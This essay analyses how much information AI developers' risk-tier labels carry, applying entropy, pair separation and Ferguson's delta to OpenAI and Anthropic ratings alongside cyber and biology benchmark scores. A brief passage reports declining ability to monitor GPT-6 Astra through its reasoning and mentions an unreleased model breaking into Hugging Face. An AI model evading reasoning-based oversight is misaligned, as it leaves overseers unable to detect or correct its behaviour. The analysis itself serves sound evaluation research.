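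On 17 November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity, the same tier as GPT-6.2 Astra. The Sol line had moved up from High in eight weeks, and the cybersecurity label no longer distinguished the two models in the new release. They differed in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, the first model it had released at that level, and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) led with this difference, since the other two ratings were identical.

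Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High "rather than dodging". That praise makes sense only if companies have some discretion over whether to report a tier, and the biology ratings suggest that they do. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved Critical in biology but was not confident that they didn't. Someone with that much doubt might have called for a Critical label as a precaution. OpenAI's tests for Critical in biology leave room for such disagreement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced two of its three earlier tests, described the new pass marks as preliminary, and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

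### Anthropic's thresholds after February 2026

Anthropic's models are harder to place in tiers after February 2026, when the company stopped defining future ASLs. According to third-party notes titled *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, Anthropic now puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2* of the same notes identifies Claude Mythos Preview as the first model Anthropic evaluated this way.

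Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview more drastically than any earlier Claude model by not releasing it to the public. According to the notes on Anthropic's policy, the policy did not require this. Anthropic made a separate judgement about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a risk for which its earlier policy had set no threshold, so a count of tiers would not reflect the decision.

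The newer cards use two thresholds for biology. CB-1 is the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 is the ability to stand in for the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons of either kind. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

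These thresholds are easier to compare with OpenAI's than the ASLs were. CB-1 resembles OpenAI's High in biology and CB-2 resembles Critical, though the wording differs too much to treat them as equal. By late 2026 both companies had placed leading models past their thresholds for helping novices and, with some doubt, short of their thresholds for new weapons.

### Shares of the most common tier

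One measure of crowding is the share of models released in each half-year that fall in the most common tier. This share depends on whether the count includes every release or only flagships, each the most capable general-purpose model its developer had released at the time.

For Anthropic, the count is fairly simple up to the rewrite of its policy:

| Half-year | All releases | Flagships only |
|---|---|---|
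| Jan–Jun 2024 | ASL-2, 4 of 4 | ASL-2, 2 of 2 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | ASL-2, 2 of 2 | ASL-2, 1 of 1 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | ASL-2, 2 of 3 | ASL-2 and ASL-3, 1 each |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | ASL-3, 3 of 4 | ASL-3, 3 of 3 |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | ASL-3, 2 of 2 | ASL-3, 1 of 1 |

The full set of releases includes the models in the first table, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October 2024 update, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Claude Opus 4.1. In the second half of 2025, every flagship was at ASL-3, so the tiers distinguish between models only when all releases are counted, because Haiku 4.5 had a different label from the rest.

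OpenAI has released so many variants and updates that a full count for earlier years would depend heavily on what counts as a model. Its flagships are easier to follow:

| Half-year | Flagships | Biology | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | High, 3 of 3 | Below High, 3 of 3 | Below High, 3 of 3 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 | High, 2 of 2 | High, 2 of 2 | Below High, 2 of 2 |
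| Jul–Nov 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | High, 3 of 3 | Critical, 2 of 3 | Below High, 2 of 3 |

Of the eight flagships, three were below High in cybersecurity, three were at High and two were at Critical. Pooling the periods is misleading because this almost even spread comes from change over time. Within each of the first two half-years, all the flagships had the same cybersecurity label. Someone tracking OpenAI's progress would have seen the label change twice in about a year, but it would not have helped anyone choose between its best models in, say, May 2026.

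For the second half of 2026, flagships can be compared with a wider group, the eight models that OpenAI covered in its three main system cards.

| Risk | All eight models | Three flagships |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | High, 8 of 8 (100%) | High, 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Cybersecurity | High, 5 of 8 (63%) | Critical, 2 of 3 (67%) |
| AI self-improvement | Below High, 7 of 8 (88%) | Below High, 2 of 3 (67%) |

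The two cybersecurity shares are nearly equal, but they refer to different tiers. Across all models, most are at High, and some are in the tier above. Among flagships, most are at Critical, the top tier, which begins to look like a ceiling effect. But there are only three flagships, and one different verdict would have reversed the result.

Many models share the same biology tier, whichever way they are counted. Five of the eight models are rated High in biology, High in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol share a different combination of ratings, and only GPT-6.2 Astra has a combination that no other model shares.

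The eight models omit some of OpenAI's releases from those months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered updated versions of two models in October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra later that month, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covered a model for the life sciences. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Adding these five would bring the total to 13, and the share at High in cybersecurity could then be anywhere from 38% to 77%, depending on their tiers. The claim that High was the most common tier is therefore less certain than the 63% figure suggests.

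None of Google DeepMind's three models in the first table reached a critical capability level, so they all fall in the same group when ranked by the number of levels reached. Each set off at least one early-warning alert, but even counting alerts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had the same result in cybersecurity, despite being released five months apart.

### Counting one model twice

Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and was at first available only to a few trusted partners. They should count as one model on a ladder of capabilities, because their underlying capability is the same. They could reasonably count as two, and even have different labels, on a ladder of safeguards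 such as the ASLs.

OpenAI's dots, the personal agents it launched in September, run on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI gave them the same biology and cybersecurity ratings as Astra. Counting dots separately would add another Critical entry for the same model.

Developers often decide a smaller model's tier by comparing it with a stronger model. OpenAI did not run its tests for Critical in biology on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High. Anthropic began its assessment of Claude Opus 5 from the finding that it was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic likewise noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier.

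This is a sensible way to save effort, and it is good evidence that a weaker model has not reached a higher tier, but it is not evidence that the weaker model belongs in the same tier as the stronger one. In a count of all releases, each label counts as a separate finding, though some are closer to copies. This is a reason to count only flagships, but customers who can buy the smaller models still have reason to care about the count of all releases.

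### Models and changes outside the count

Developers mostly publish designations when they release a model. Astra was an exception, because OpenAI announced its possible Critical status four weeks before release. The unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in July has no row, nor does any other model a company has kept for its own use. In November, OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was "deploying externally" at High in self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal model reached that level earlier. If companies hold back their most dangerous models, counting only released ones will make the upper tiers look emptier than they are.

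Some released models have no designation of their own. The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, the more powerful version. The count also excludes companies that publish no tiers, however capable their models are, so the shares cover only three developers.

The labels have also changed meaning. A model rated "below High" in 2025 might have been rated either Low or Medium a few months earlier. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, so it judged the two models by slightly different standards.

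The tests for a tier can change while its definition stays the same. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the two benchmarks for its High tier in cybersecurity because its models had saturated them. It still placed GPT-6 Sol and Luna in High, but the newer tests mainly checked whether a model had reached Critical. A model that belonged below High would now be harder to recognise, and OpenAI would have little reason to look for one.

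## How much information a tier label carries

The share of models in the most common tier is easy to calculate, but it doesn't reflect how the other models are distributed. If six of a developer's ten models are at High, the share is 60% whether the other four are in one tier or split between two. Entropy and pair separation take every tier into account. Both can be computed from public labels alone, without knowing how capable the models are, but this also limits what they can show.

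### Ten models in two tiers

Suppose a developer has ten models and two tiers, and a customer learns the tier of one model picked at random. If each tier has five models, the label cuts the list of candidates in half. This is one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If one tier has nine models and the other has one, the customer usually learns only that the model is one of the nine, which was already likely. One time in ten, the label identifies the model exactly.

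Entropy averages over these outcomes. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of models in each tier, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and an empty tier adds nothing. In the nine-to-one case, the rare label carries 3.32 bits and the common one 0.15, so the average is 0.47. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tiers, which is how many equally full tiers would carry the same information.

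Pair separation counts the pairs of models that the labels place in different tiers. With n models, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in total.

| Split of ten models | Entropy (bits) | Effective tiers | Pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 25 of 45 (56%) |
| 7 and 3 | 0.88 | 1.84 | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| 9 and 1 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 9 of 45 (20%) |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 45 |

Among ten models, even the best two-tier label, an even split, leaves 20 of the 45 pairs in the same tier. That split provides 1 bit of information, less than a third of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one model.

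Entropy and pair separation can disagree once there are three tiers. A split of eight, one and one has slightly more entropy than a split of seven and three (0.92 bits against 0.88), because the two rare labels are very informative when they occur. But it separates only 17 pairs instead of 21. Pair separation is more useful for comparing models, while entropy is more useful for measuring how much a typical label adds to what a reader already knew.

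### Ferguson's delta

Psychometricians have a close relative of pair separation called Ferguson's delta, after a 1949 paper on test discrimination. It divides the number of differences a test finds between people by the largest number it could have found with that many score levels. For n people and q levels, with f₁, f₂ and so on people at each level,

δ = (n² − f₁² − f₂² − …) / (n² − n²/q)

On a two-tier ladder with ten models, the labels can separate at most 25 pairs. The five-and-five split reaches that maximum, so its delta is 1. The nine-and-one split separates 9 pairs, so its delta is 9/25, or 0.36. Delta measures how well a developer uses the tiers it has. It can equal 1 while nearly half the pairs share a label, so it is a poor guide for a customer who wants to know whether the tiers can distinguish two models.

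Hankins (2007), in *Questionnaire discrimination*, extended the formula to questionnaires with more than two answers per question and applied it to data from 14,761 people in a British household survey. They had answered twelve questions about their mental health, each with four possible answers, which researchers can score from 0 to 3 or merge into 0 and 1. Totals from the two methods correlated at 0.90, but merging the answers put 54.2% of people at the lowest possible total and lowered delta from 0.96 to 0.73. Standard reliability checks would not have shown this loss, because both methods were about equally reliable.

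Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, wanted to abandon the delta index. They gave the same depression questionnaire to two groups. Among employees, 84.8% scored zero and delta was 0.295. Among patients with depressive symptoms, 14.7% scored zero and delta was 0.977. They concluded from this difference that delta describes the people who take a test and is not a useful measure of the test. They also saw no point in distinguishing between employees who were all free of depression.

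Their first point also applies to tiers. A low value shows only that a ladder fits its current models badly, not that it is badly made. But developers write ladders for particular models and can revise them, so a bad fit is still worth knowing about. The remark about healthy employees holds for a developer that uses tiers only to trigger safeguards, but not for a customer comparing two models.

A more serious objection is that delta ignores measurement error. Terluin and colleagues took 30 imaginary people spread evenly over a ten-point scale and added a realistic amount of error to their scores. Some people with the same true score now had different scores, and some pairs reversed order, yet delta barely moved from 1. Delta, entropy and pair separation all count a mistaken difference as a success. Hankins's follow-up, *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, acknowledges that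 discrimination in this sense involves no outside criterion. *Comparison of Ferguson’s δ and the Gini coefficient* notes Hankins's reply that delta was meant to be used alongside reliability and validity.

The entropy of a tier label is an upper limit on how much information the label can carry about capability. If two tiers each hold half the models and one label in ten is wrong in each tier, the label still has 1 bit of entropy but carries only 0.53 bits about the models' true positions. Finding out how many labels are wrong requires a measure of capability that is independent of the tiers.

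### What a cut does to a continuous quantity

Entropy does not depend on the order of the tiers. To see how much a label improves an estimate of capability, suppose capability is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Without a label, the best guess for any model is 50, with a typical error of 10 points.

With one threshold at 50, the models above it average 58 and those below it average 42. Someone who knows a model's tier can guess 58 or 42 instead of 50, which reduces the typical error to about 6. The label accounts for 64% of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

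The general formula follows from the averages in the two tiers. Let p be the share of models above the cut, and φ(z) the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. Measured in standard deviations from the overall mean, the models above the cut average φ(z)/p and those below it average −φ(z)/(1 − p). Squaring both averages and weighting them by the two shares gives

share of variance kept = φ(z)² / (p(1 − p))

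The share of the variance that the label keeps is largest when the cut is at the median, and it falls quickly towards either end. With 90% of models on one side, the label keeps 34% of the variance. With 98% on one side, it keeps 12%, and the typical error is 9.4 points, only slightly smaller than with no label.

A tier label can lose information even if its threshold stays fixed. If the threshold starts at the median and every model improves by 1.28 standard deviations, 90% of models are now above it. After an improvement of 2.05 standard deviations, 98% are above it, and the share of variance the label captures has fallen from 64% to 12%.

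Adding thresholds helps, but how much depends on where they go. The statistician D. R. Cox (1957) asked how to group observations to keep as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for normally distributed data. *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984) lists several later studies of the loss from grouping a normal quantity in other statistical tasks. The results for variance are as follows.

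| Thresholds | Share of models in each tier, lowest first | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the median | 50%, 50% | 64% |
| One, at the 90th percentile | 90%, 10% | 34% |
| Two, at the 90th and 98th percentiles | 90%, 8%, 2% | 35% |
| Two, placed as well as possible | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| Three, placed as well as possible | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |

Where the thresholds fall can matter more than how many there are. A single threshold in the middle keeps almost twice as much information as two near the top. Even with an unlimited number of tiers above the 90th percentile, enough to give the exact capability of every model there, the labels would keep only 36% of the information, because nine in ten models would still be in the bottom tier.

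The exact placement of the thresholds matters less once they are roughly in the right region. Splitting the models into equal thirds keeps 79%, nearly as much as the best possible pair of thresholds.

The capabilities of real models may not follow a bell curve. Suppose a developer sells three small models with capabilities of 20, 21 and 22 and three large ones at 60, 61 and 62. A single threshold anywhere between the two groups keeps 99.8% of the variance, but a threshold at 70 keeps none, because it puts all six models in the same tier. A short ladder can work very well when models come in clusters and the threshold falls in the gap.

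Developers also have a good reason not to put thresholds in the middle of their models' current range. A threshold is supposed to mark the point where new precautions become necessary, and there is no reason to expect that point to coincide with the median model. Placing thresholds according to danger sacrifices information about the ordinary differences between models.

### The measures applied to the published labels

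The table below applies all these measures to groups of models that OpenAI and Anthropic have designated. The Anthropic figures for late 2026 draw on its Transparency Hub, which summarizes the assessment of each model (Anthropic, 2026). All twelve entries there from April to October 2026 fall under CB-1, the threshold for helping someone with basic training make a known weapon. The table includes only the seven from June onwards that Anthropic released for general use. Delta assumes three positions on each ladder, and the last column assumes a normal distribution.

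| Models | Risk | Labels | Entropy (bits) | Effective tiers | Pairs separated | Delta | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jul–Nov 2026 | Biology | 8 High | 0 | 1 | 0 of 28 | 0 | 0% |
| OpenAI, Jul–Nov 2026 | Cybersecurity | 5 High, 3 Critical | 0.95 | 1.94 | 15 of 28 | 0.70 | 61% |
| OpenAI, Jul–Nov 2026 | AI self-improvement | 7 below High, 1 High | 0.54 | 1.46 | 7 of 28 | 0.33 | 39% |
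| Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2025 | Overall | 2 ASL-2, 1 ASL-3 | 0.92 | 1.89 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 59% |
| Anthropic, Jul–Dec 2025 | Overall | 1 ASL-2, 3 ASL-3 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 3 of 6 | 0.56 | 54% |
| Anthropic, Jan–Feb 2026 | Overall | 2 ASL-3 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic, Jun–Oct 2026 | Biology | 7 CB-1 | 0 | 1 | 0 of 21 | 0 | 0% |

OpenAI's cybersecurity label carries a surprising amount of information, close to the most that two occupied tiers allow. The biology labels at both companies carry no information. Google DeepMind's label also scores zero on every measure if it records whether a model reached a critical capability level, since none of the company's three models in the record did.

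Each ladder in the table has three positions, but none has an effective number of tiers above two. OpenAI's tests in November were similarly limited, covering only one threshold each in cybersecurity and self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section of tests for Critical but not High in cybersecurity, and for High but not Critical in self-improvement.

These numbers change easily because the groups are small. If OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in biology, the entropy of the biology label would have risen from zero to 0.81 bits, and the label would have separated 12 of the 28 pairs. The numbers also depend on which versions count as separate models. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, which it treated as High in both domains, while keeping the July versions in its coding and work products. Counting the updated versions separately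 brings the total to ten models and lowers the share of pairs that the cybersecurity label separates from 54% to 47%.

A good score also doesn't show that the labels are right. Assigning each of the eight models to High or Critical by coin toss would separate 14 pairs on average, and OpenAI's cybersecurity labels separate 15. Those labels get their value from the testing behind them, which none of these measures can capture.

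### Reading several labels together

OpenAI publishes a rating for each kind of risk, and a reader can combine a model's ratings into a profile. Five of the eight models share one profile, two share another, and one has its own. All eight have the same biology rating, so it doesn't help distinguish them.

The combined profile carries 1.30 bits and separates 17 of the 28 pairs, compared with 0.95 bits and 15 pairs for cybersecurity alone, and it requires no extra testing. The separate labels add up to 1.50 bits, but some of that information overlaps because the only model at High in self-improvement is also at Critical in cybersecurity. Two labels of one bit each would carry two bits together if they were unrelated, but only one if they always rose together.

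All seven of Anthropic's general releases from June to October 2026 carry the CB-1 label, and none had crossed the threshold for AI research, so Anthropic's profile does not separate them. But the company gave Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 broader biology protections, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 got the narrower set. If the choice of safeguards were a label, it would carry 0.99 bits and separate 12 of 21 pairs. Anthropic evidently had a usable distinction within CB-1, and published it in the model summaries without giving it a tier.

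Telling two models apart is easier than ranking them. OpenAI's three profiles happen to be rankable, because each rarer profile is at least as high as the more common ones in every area. But a model rated Critical in biology and High in cybersecurity would have a different profile from GPT-6 Astra's without being more or less dangerous overall.

Risk matrices have this problem too. A risk matrix is a grid on which an organization rates each hazard's probability on one short scale and its severity on another, then reads the overall level of risk from the square where the two ratings meet. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in 2008 that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox called range compression. The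 order is clear when one hazard is low on both scales and another is high on both, but when one is more probable and the other more severe, the order depends on exact values that the grid doesn't record.

The 10% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 54%, because Cox counted only the pairs that a matrix is sure to rank correctly, while pair separation counts every pair with different labels, whether or not the labels rank them correctly.

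A matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One hazard spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other ten pounds once a week. The first adds up to more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second, but the matrix ranks the second higher because each spill is larger.

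Such errors become more common when the more probable hazards tend to be less severe. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's paper, notes that under this negative correlation a matrix can do worse than ranking hazards at random. Capability tiers are probably less prone to this problem, since dangerous capabilities tend to rise together. But if a developer has removed one kind of dangerous knowledge from an otherwise strong model, adding up that model's tiers to get an overall score risks repeating the mistake with the fuel spills.

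### Labels that a reader could have predicted

The calculations so far assume a reader who knows how many models are in each tier but nothing else about the model. Most readers know more, including what label the previous model had. A reader who is 95% sure that the next flagship will have the same label as the last one gets only 0.07 bits from learning that it does, but 4.3 bits from learning that the label has changed. On average the label gives this reader 0.29 bits, and about three quarters of that comes from the rare occasions when it changes.

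The cybersecurity labels of OpenAI's eight flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra mostly reflect when each model was released. The models are spread almost evenly over the three positions, so their pooled labels carry 1.56 bits and separate 21 of 28 pairs, with a nearly perfect delta of 0.98. However, 1.22 of the 1.56 bits reflect the half-year of release, leaving 0.34 for differences between flagships released in the same half-year. Likewise, 19 of the 21 separated pairs consist of models from different half-years.

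The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of how companies test for dangerous abilities, recorded GPT-5 as High in biology. Every new OpenAI flagship over the following year had the same label, so each one could have been predicted from the GPT-5 entry.

A change of label can give readers new information. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) put the new tier in its headline. Its summary also mentioned a substantial decline in how well people can monitor the model by reading its reasoning, but that finding has no tier and did not make the headline. By September, anyone who had read OpenAI's August warning that it could not rule out Critical already had much of the information in the new label.

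How much a reader learns from a tier label therefore depends on what they already know. When OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High in self-improvement, Mowshowitz wrote that the capability was "also to be expected". A reader that well informed learned more from the label about what OpenAI was willing to report than about what the model could do.

An unchanged label can also be informative if a change was a real possibility. The August update of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High in cybersecurity, as almost anyone would have predicted, so its label conveyed little information. GPT-6 Sol also stayed at High in September, but by then its sibling model Astra was at Critical, and a reader might reasonably have thought High and Critical equally likely for Sol. The High label gave that reader one bit of information.

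## Differences between models that share a tier

Entropy and pair separation treat all models with the same label as equal. If the models are nearly equal, a crowded tier loses little information. Test scores give some idea of how far apart they are. In July 2026, OpenAI published enough scores to compare three models that it had just placed in the same tiers.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

GPT-5.6 was the first family in which OpenAI rated the smaller and faster models High in any area. OpenAI rated all three models High but added that "their underlying capability profiles differ". The scores below come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), and include those of GPT-5.5, the High-rated flagship from that spring.

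| Test | Luna | Terra | Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 85.2% | 91.8% | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 48.9% | 57.7% | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| ExploitBench | 33.2% | 52.9% | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| ExploitGym | 12.4% | 23.2% | 33.7% | 15.1% |
| GeneBench Pro | 10.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| MedChemBench | 30.4% | 35.0% | 48.3% | 35.5% |

The first four tests are about cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser engines and demonstrate them. ExploitBench starts from known flaws and gives partial credit for each of 16 steps towards taking over the program, while ExploitGym gives credit only for a finished exploit. The last two tests, in genomics and medicinal chemistry, measure general scientific skill, which is only loosely related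 to making weapons.

Sol scored more than twice as high as Luna on ExploitBench and nearly three times as high on ExploitGym. However, Sol's 33.7% on ExploitGym comes from runs of up to six hours. It scored 24.9% with a two-hour limit, the same limit GPT-5.5 had. If Terra also had two hours, Sol's lead over it with equal time was 1.7 points rather than 10.5.

Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on five of the six tests. On ExploitGym, OpenAI grouped Luna with GPT-5.4 and Terra with GPT-5.5, and put Sol ahead of them all. The three models released in July therefore covered roughly the same range as three successive flagships, and that whole range fell within the High tier in cybersecurity.

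The models' scores differ by more than noise, but this does not mean that Sol is twice as dangerous as Luna. A test score depends on which tasks the test's designers chose, and a 30-point difference on ExploitBench may matter a lot or very little to a real attacker.

The tests that OpenAI uses for the High threshold in biology are less helpful for comparing models. Each has a pass mark based on how well experts do, and in the text of the card OpenAI gives only the family's best score. Sol scored 55.5% on troubleshooting virology experiments, against a pass mark of 31%, and 48.0% on correcting errors in laboratory protocols, against a pass mark of 36.4%. Terra had the best score on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, 84.1% against a pass mark of 80%. GPT-5.5 had scored higher than any of the new models on the protocol-correction and multiple-choice tests, and OpenAI thought this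 might be noise in tests that had become too easy. Every model failed the fourth test, which was about published protocols.

Terra also beat Sol on two of the tests for AI self-improvement, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model (14.5% against 9.7%). On OpenAI's combined index for that area, Sol scored 57.9, Terra 56.3 and Luna 41.9, so a new threshold would most naturally go between Terra and Luna. On ExploitBench, the three models are spaced about 20 points apart, so there is no obvious place for a threshold.

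### A year at High in biology

OpenAI has given every flagship model from GPT-5 onward a High rating in biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and OpenAI also published its results for o3, the last flagship rated below High.

| SecureBio test | o3 (below High) | GPT-5 (High) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
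| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% | 53.5% |
| Human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 68.4% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| World-class biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | 68.3% |

In SecureBio's results, GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o3 on three of the four tests, yet the two models are in different tiers. Sol scored 12 to 21 points higher than GPT-5 but is in the same tier as GPT-5. Anyone who relied on the tier labels would see a change between o3 and GPT-5 but miss the much larger one over the following year.

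The comparison makes Sol look somewhat better than it should. SecureBio reported the best result from several configurations of GPT-5.6, including one without the usual refusals, and may have changed its tests between the two summers. But GPT-5 rarely refused on these tests, and its own version without refusals did no better. The change of tier between o3 and GPT-5 reflected OpenAI's growing doubt at least as much as any new ability, because the company had begun using High as a precaution with ChatGPT agent, released between the two models.

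Sol improved much less on GPT-5.5 near the top of the tier. OpenAI has three tests for the Critical threshold in biology, and Sol was below the provisional pass mark on all of them. It scored 0.529 on predicting which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, barely above GPT-5.5's 0.528 and below the pass mark of 0.600. It beat a standard software tool at designing DNA sequences 13.7% of the time, but needed 90% to pass. It improved noticeably on GPT-5.5 only at picking out proteins that bind to a target, rising from 0.4% to 7.6% against a pass mark of 30%.

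The High tier in biology is therefore wide. Models can improve much at the practical skills that matter for a novice and still be far from what OpenAI expects a Critical model to do for an expert. The width isn't necessarily a mistake, since helping a novice copy a known weapon is very different from helping an expert invent a new one, and OpenAI may see no natural place for a threshold between them.

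### The first and last High models in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, and Sol was the last new flagship to get that rating before Astra reached Critical. The best comparison between the two happens to come from a change in OpenAI's tests. By July, OpenAI's models could solve most of its old capture-the-flag challenges every time, so it replaced them with 63 harder ones, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved them even with a lot of computing power. Sol solved 96.7% of the new set and Luna 85.2%.

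Choosing tasks because one model failed them exaggerates that model's weakness, since some of those failures will have been bad luck. The challenges were also public, so later models could have seen solutions in their training data. Still, neither problem seems likely to explain how models went from seldom solving these challenges to almost always solving them in five months. The first model rated High in cybersecurity was almost certainly much weaker than the last.

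The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 is smaller, and outside testers disagreed about its size. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. On the institute's expert-level challenges, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, each with a margin of error of about ten points.

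Irregular, a security company, found Sol "on-par or slightly stronger" compared with GPT-5.5. When tested on finding new flaws in current products, Sol succeeded on 11% of the easy tasks and GPT-5.5 on 6%, and neither solved any of the hardest. Sol averaged 28% on long simulated operations, about three points more than GPT-5.5, but led by more than 25 points on ExploitBench. The gap between two High models depends heavily on the test, which makes it hard to add a threshold between them.

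OpenAI also ran Astra, the first Critical model, on ExploitBench, so its score can be compared with those of the High models. Astra scored 100%, 26.5 points above Sol. The gap between Sol and Luna, both rated High, was larger, with Sol 40.3 points ahead. Astra's lead is probably understated because no model can score above 100%, and OpenAI gave more weight to expert tests on hardened systems in its decision. Even so, these results don't show the High models clustered tightly together, far below Critical.

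### Claude models under ASL-3

METR, a research nonprofit, measures models by their time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person would take to do each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This puts models released months apart on the same scale.

Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all had the same safety level, ASL-3, but METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was nearly eleven times its estimate for Opus 4. METR estimated about 80 minutes for Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, released six months later. Its first estimate for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14 and a half hours on a revised set of tasks.

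The later estimates are very imprecise because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to more than 20, and the one for Opus 4.6 from 6 hours to 98. Even so, the lower bound for Opus 4.6 is well above 80 minutes. A more serious objection is that Anthropic put these models under ASL-3 because of the risk that they could help people make weapons, which the time horizon doesn't measure. A model can become far better at long programming tasks without knowing more virology. The time horizon is more relevant to Anthropic's thresholds for AI research.

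Anthropic's models also differ greatly in cybersecurity. OpenAI listed ExploitBench scores of 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, 74.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 78% for Claude Mythos 5. Any set of cyberattack tiers would probably reflect the 34-point gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's earlier policy set no threshold for cybersecurity.

### From 27% to 76% below High

Models can also improve a great deal without reaching the first threshold. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The cybersecurity tier stayed the same because OpenAI had concluded that the GPT-5 series did not meet the High threshold, and its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reached the same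 conclusion about the new model, while calling it "very capable" in cybersecurity.

Codex-Max also improved on GPT-5 in OpenAI's simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. It passed all four of the older scenarios for which OpenAI listed both models' results, while GPT-5 passed none. Among the new scenarios, Codex-Max failed only the most complicated one and got partway through another.

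According to OpenAI, past attacks that caused severe harm had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale without being caught. OpenAI had one test for each skill, and a model had to excel at all three to be considered for High. Codex-Max stayed in the same tier because it still made occasional mistakes on the consistency test, and OpenAI thought such mistakes were incompatible with large-scale attacks. When a tier requires several skills at once, the weakest one determines the tier, so a large gain in another skill doesn't change it. The Safety Advisory Group still noticed the gain and recommended harder tests and faster work on safeguards.

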